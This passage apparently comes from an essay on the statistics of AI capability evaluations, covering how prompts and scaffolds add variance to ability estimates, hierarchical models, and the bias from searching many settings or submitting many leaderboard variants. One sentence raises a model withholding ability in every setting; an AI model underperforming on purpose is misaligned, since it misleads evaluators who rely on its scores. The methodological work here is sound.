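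The logit values in the first three rows and the s in the last are rough conversions. The 0.83 comes from a case that was highlighted as striking in its source, and the 0.9 depends on scaffolds with very few results. Still, the table suggests that scaffolds matter far more than wording, and that 0.5 is plausible for scaffolds but too high for small prompt changes.

The answer also depends on which settings the tester includes in the average. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because the testing software cut off many of the replies. Without it, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised their share to 70%. Whether such a prompt belongs in the average depends on whether real users would write it.

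A comparison between two models in the same harness needs only the model-specific part of s, because any effect the harness has on both cancels out. If each model's model-specific harness effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.9. A lead of less than about 10 points in a single harness could then be due to the harness, however many tasks the testers run. The published intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but they count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses, no pair remained separate.

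### Estimating s along with ability

Testers who run several settings can estimate s from the same results. In the design with seven settings and 300 items, the seven ability estimates should have a standard deviation of about 0.59, slightly more than 0.5 because each also includes test noise. Dividing 0.59 by √7 gives the standard error of 0.22.

Seven settings don't determine the spread very precisely. Even without test noise, an observed standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true s anywhere from 0.32 to 1.10. To allow for this, the tester should multiply the standard error by 2.45 instead of 1.96, which widens the 95% interval from ±0.43 to ±0.54. With only two settings the multiplier is 12.7, which makes the interval almost useless.

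A hierarchical model can improve on this by estimating all the sources of variation together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's software package for fitting such models. Its models work in log-odds and use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with few results. The groups can be subject areas, tasks, AI models or scaffolds.

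In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about two-thirds, midway between the two areas. The same reasoning applies to settings. If a tester runs 900 items in one scaffold and 100 in another, a plain average gives the first scaffold nine times the weight of the second, even if the estimand gives them equal weight.

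Each of these models also needs a prior for the spread between groups. In the Claude example, 95% of the prior for the spread between subject areas lies below 0.2 logits, although the two areas were 1.8 logits apart. The prior had little effect on the two success rates because there were more than a thousand answers in each area. But an analyst who reused this prior for two or three scaffolds would be assuming that s is small. If s is actually 0.5, the interval for average ability would be too narrow.

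Hierarchical models seem to handle scarce data better than the clustered bootstrap does. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affects an agent's results were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also separate the variation between repeated runs of an agent from the differences between tasks, which helps a tester decide whether to spend the budget on more runs or new tasks.

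### Searching for the best setting

A tester worried about misuse wants the best setting, not the average one. If setting effects follow a normal distribution with s = 0.5 and the tests have no noise, the best of K settings exceeds the average by the following amounts:

| Settings tried | Expected lead of the best over the average, in logits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
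| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

In this model, the lead keeps growing because a normal distribution has no upper limit. "Ability under the best setting" therefore has no fixed value until the tester specifies how many settings the search covers. Attackers who try 100 settings can expect to do 0.48 logits better than testers who tried 10. On an item that the AI model solves half the time in the testers' best setting, the attackers would succeed about 62% of the time.

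Trying more settings on one model than on another biases the comparison between them. Suppose a developer tries ten settings on its own model and one on a competitor's, and the two models have the same average ability. The developer's model will come out 0.77 logits ahead on average, and adding test questions won't reduce this. Ten settings against five still gives an advantage of 0.19 logits. If both models get ten settings, the bias disappears, but the gap still varies with luck in the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 logits.

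Test noise also inflates the score of the top-scoring setting. With the invented budget of 1,000, if a tester tries seven settings on 300 items, the top setting will appear to beat the average by 0.79 logits, but its true lead will be only 0.58. Rerunning that setting on fresh items removes this error.

A tester who only wants to find the best setting also wastes money by testing every setting on the same number of items. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) mentions earlier work that uses best-arm identification to choose a prompt template. These algorithms typically test all the candidates briefly, drop the clearly worse ones, and spend the remaining runs on the others.

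Messing uses the same best-of-K calculation to estimate how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues (2025) documented 27 private variants of Llama 4 on the site before the model's release. With 3,464 votes per model, Messing estimates the expected gain from 27 variants at 10 Elo points under human voting. The gain would be 41 points if a single AI judge with a single prompt replaced the voters, and 7 points if scores were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

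These gains come entirely from errors in scoring. By contrast, a better elicitation setting improves the model's work, so the higher score is genuine for anyone who can use that setting. It is misleading only when compared with the score of a model that had a shorter search.

### When settings aren't random draws

These calculations treat the tested settings as independent draws from the range the tester cares about, but testers choose settings they expect to work and often make new ones by editing old ones. If the seven settings share a scaffold and their effects have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the standard error is 0.40 instead of 0.22. Even an unlimited number of such settings and items would only reduce it to 0.35. Money may therefore be better spent on two scaffolds from separate teams than on six variants of one scaffold.

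The average effect may not be 0 either. If every setting lacks a tool that users will have, all the estimates are too low, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. The same happens if the model withholds ability in every setting.

A value of s borrowed from another model may be wrong as well. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured the prompt sensitivity of 50 open models with five templates and found no model family that was consistently the least sensitive. How much prompts matter also varies between tasks. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of common strategies and finds that they account for little of the variance, but that doesn't show that prompts would matter as little in a cybersecurity test.

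Finally, one setting can help on some items and not on others. These differences average out over many items if they are random, but not if they depend on the subject. Suppose a chemistry tool adds 2 logits on chemistry items and nothing elsewhere. Its average effect is 1 logit on a test that is half chemistry and 0.2 on one that is a tenth chemistry, so both θ and s depend on the mix of items. A tester who cares about chemistry needs a separate estimate for it, with enough chemistry items in every setting to detect differences between settings.
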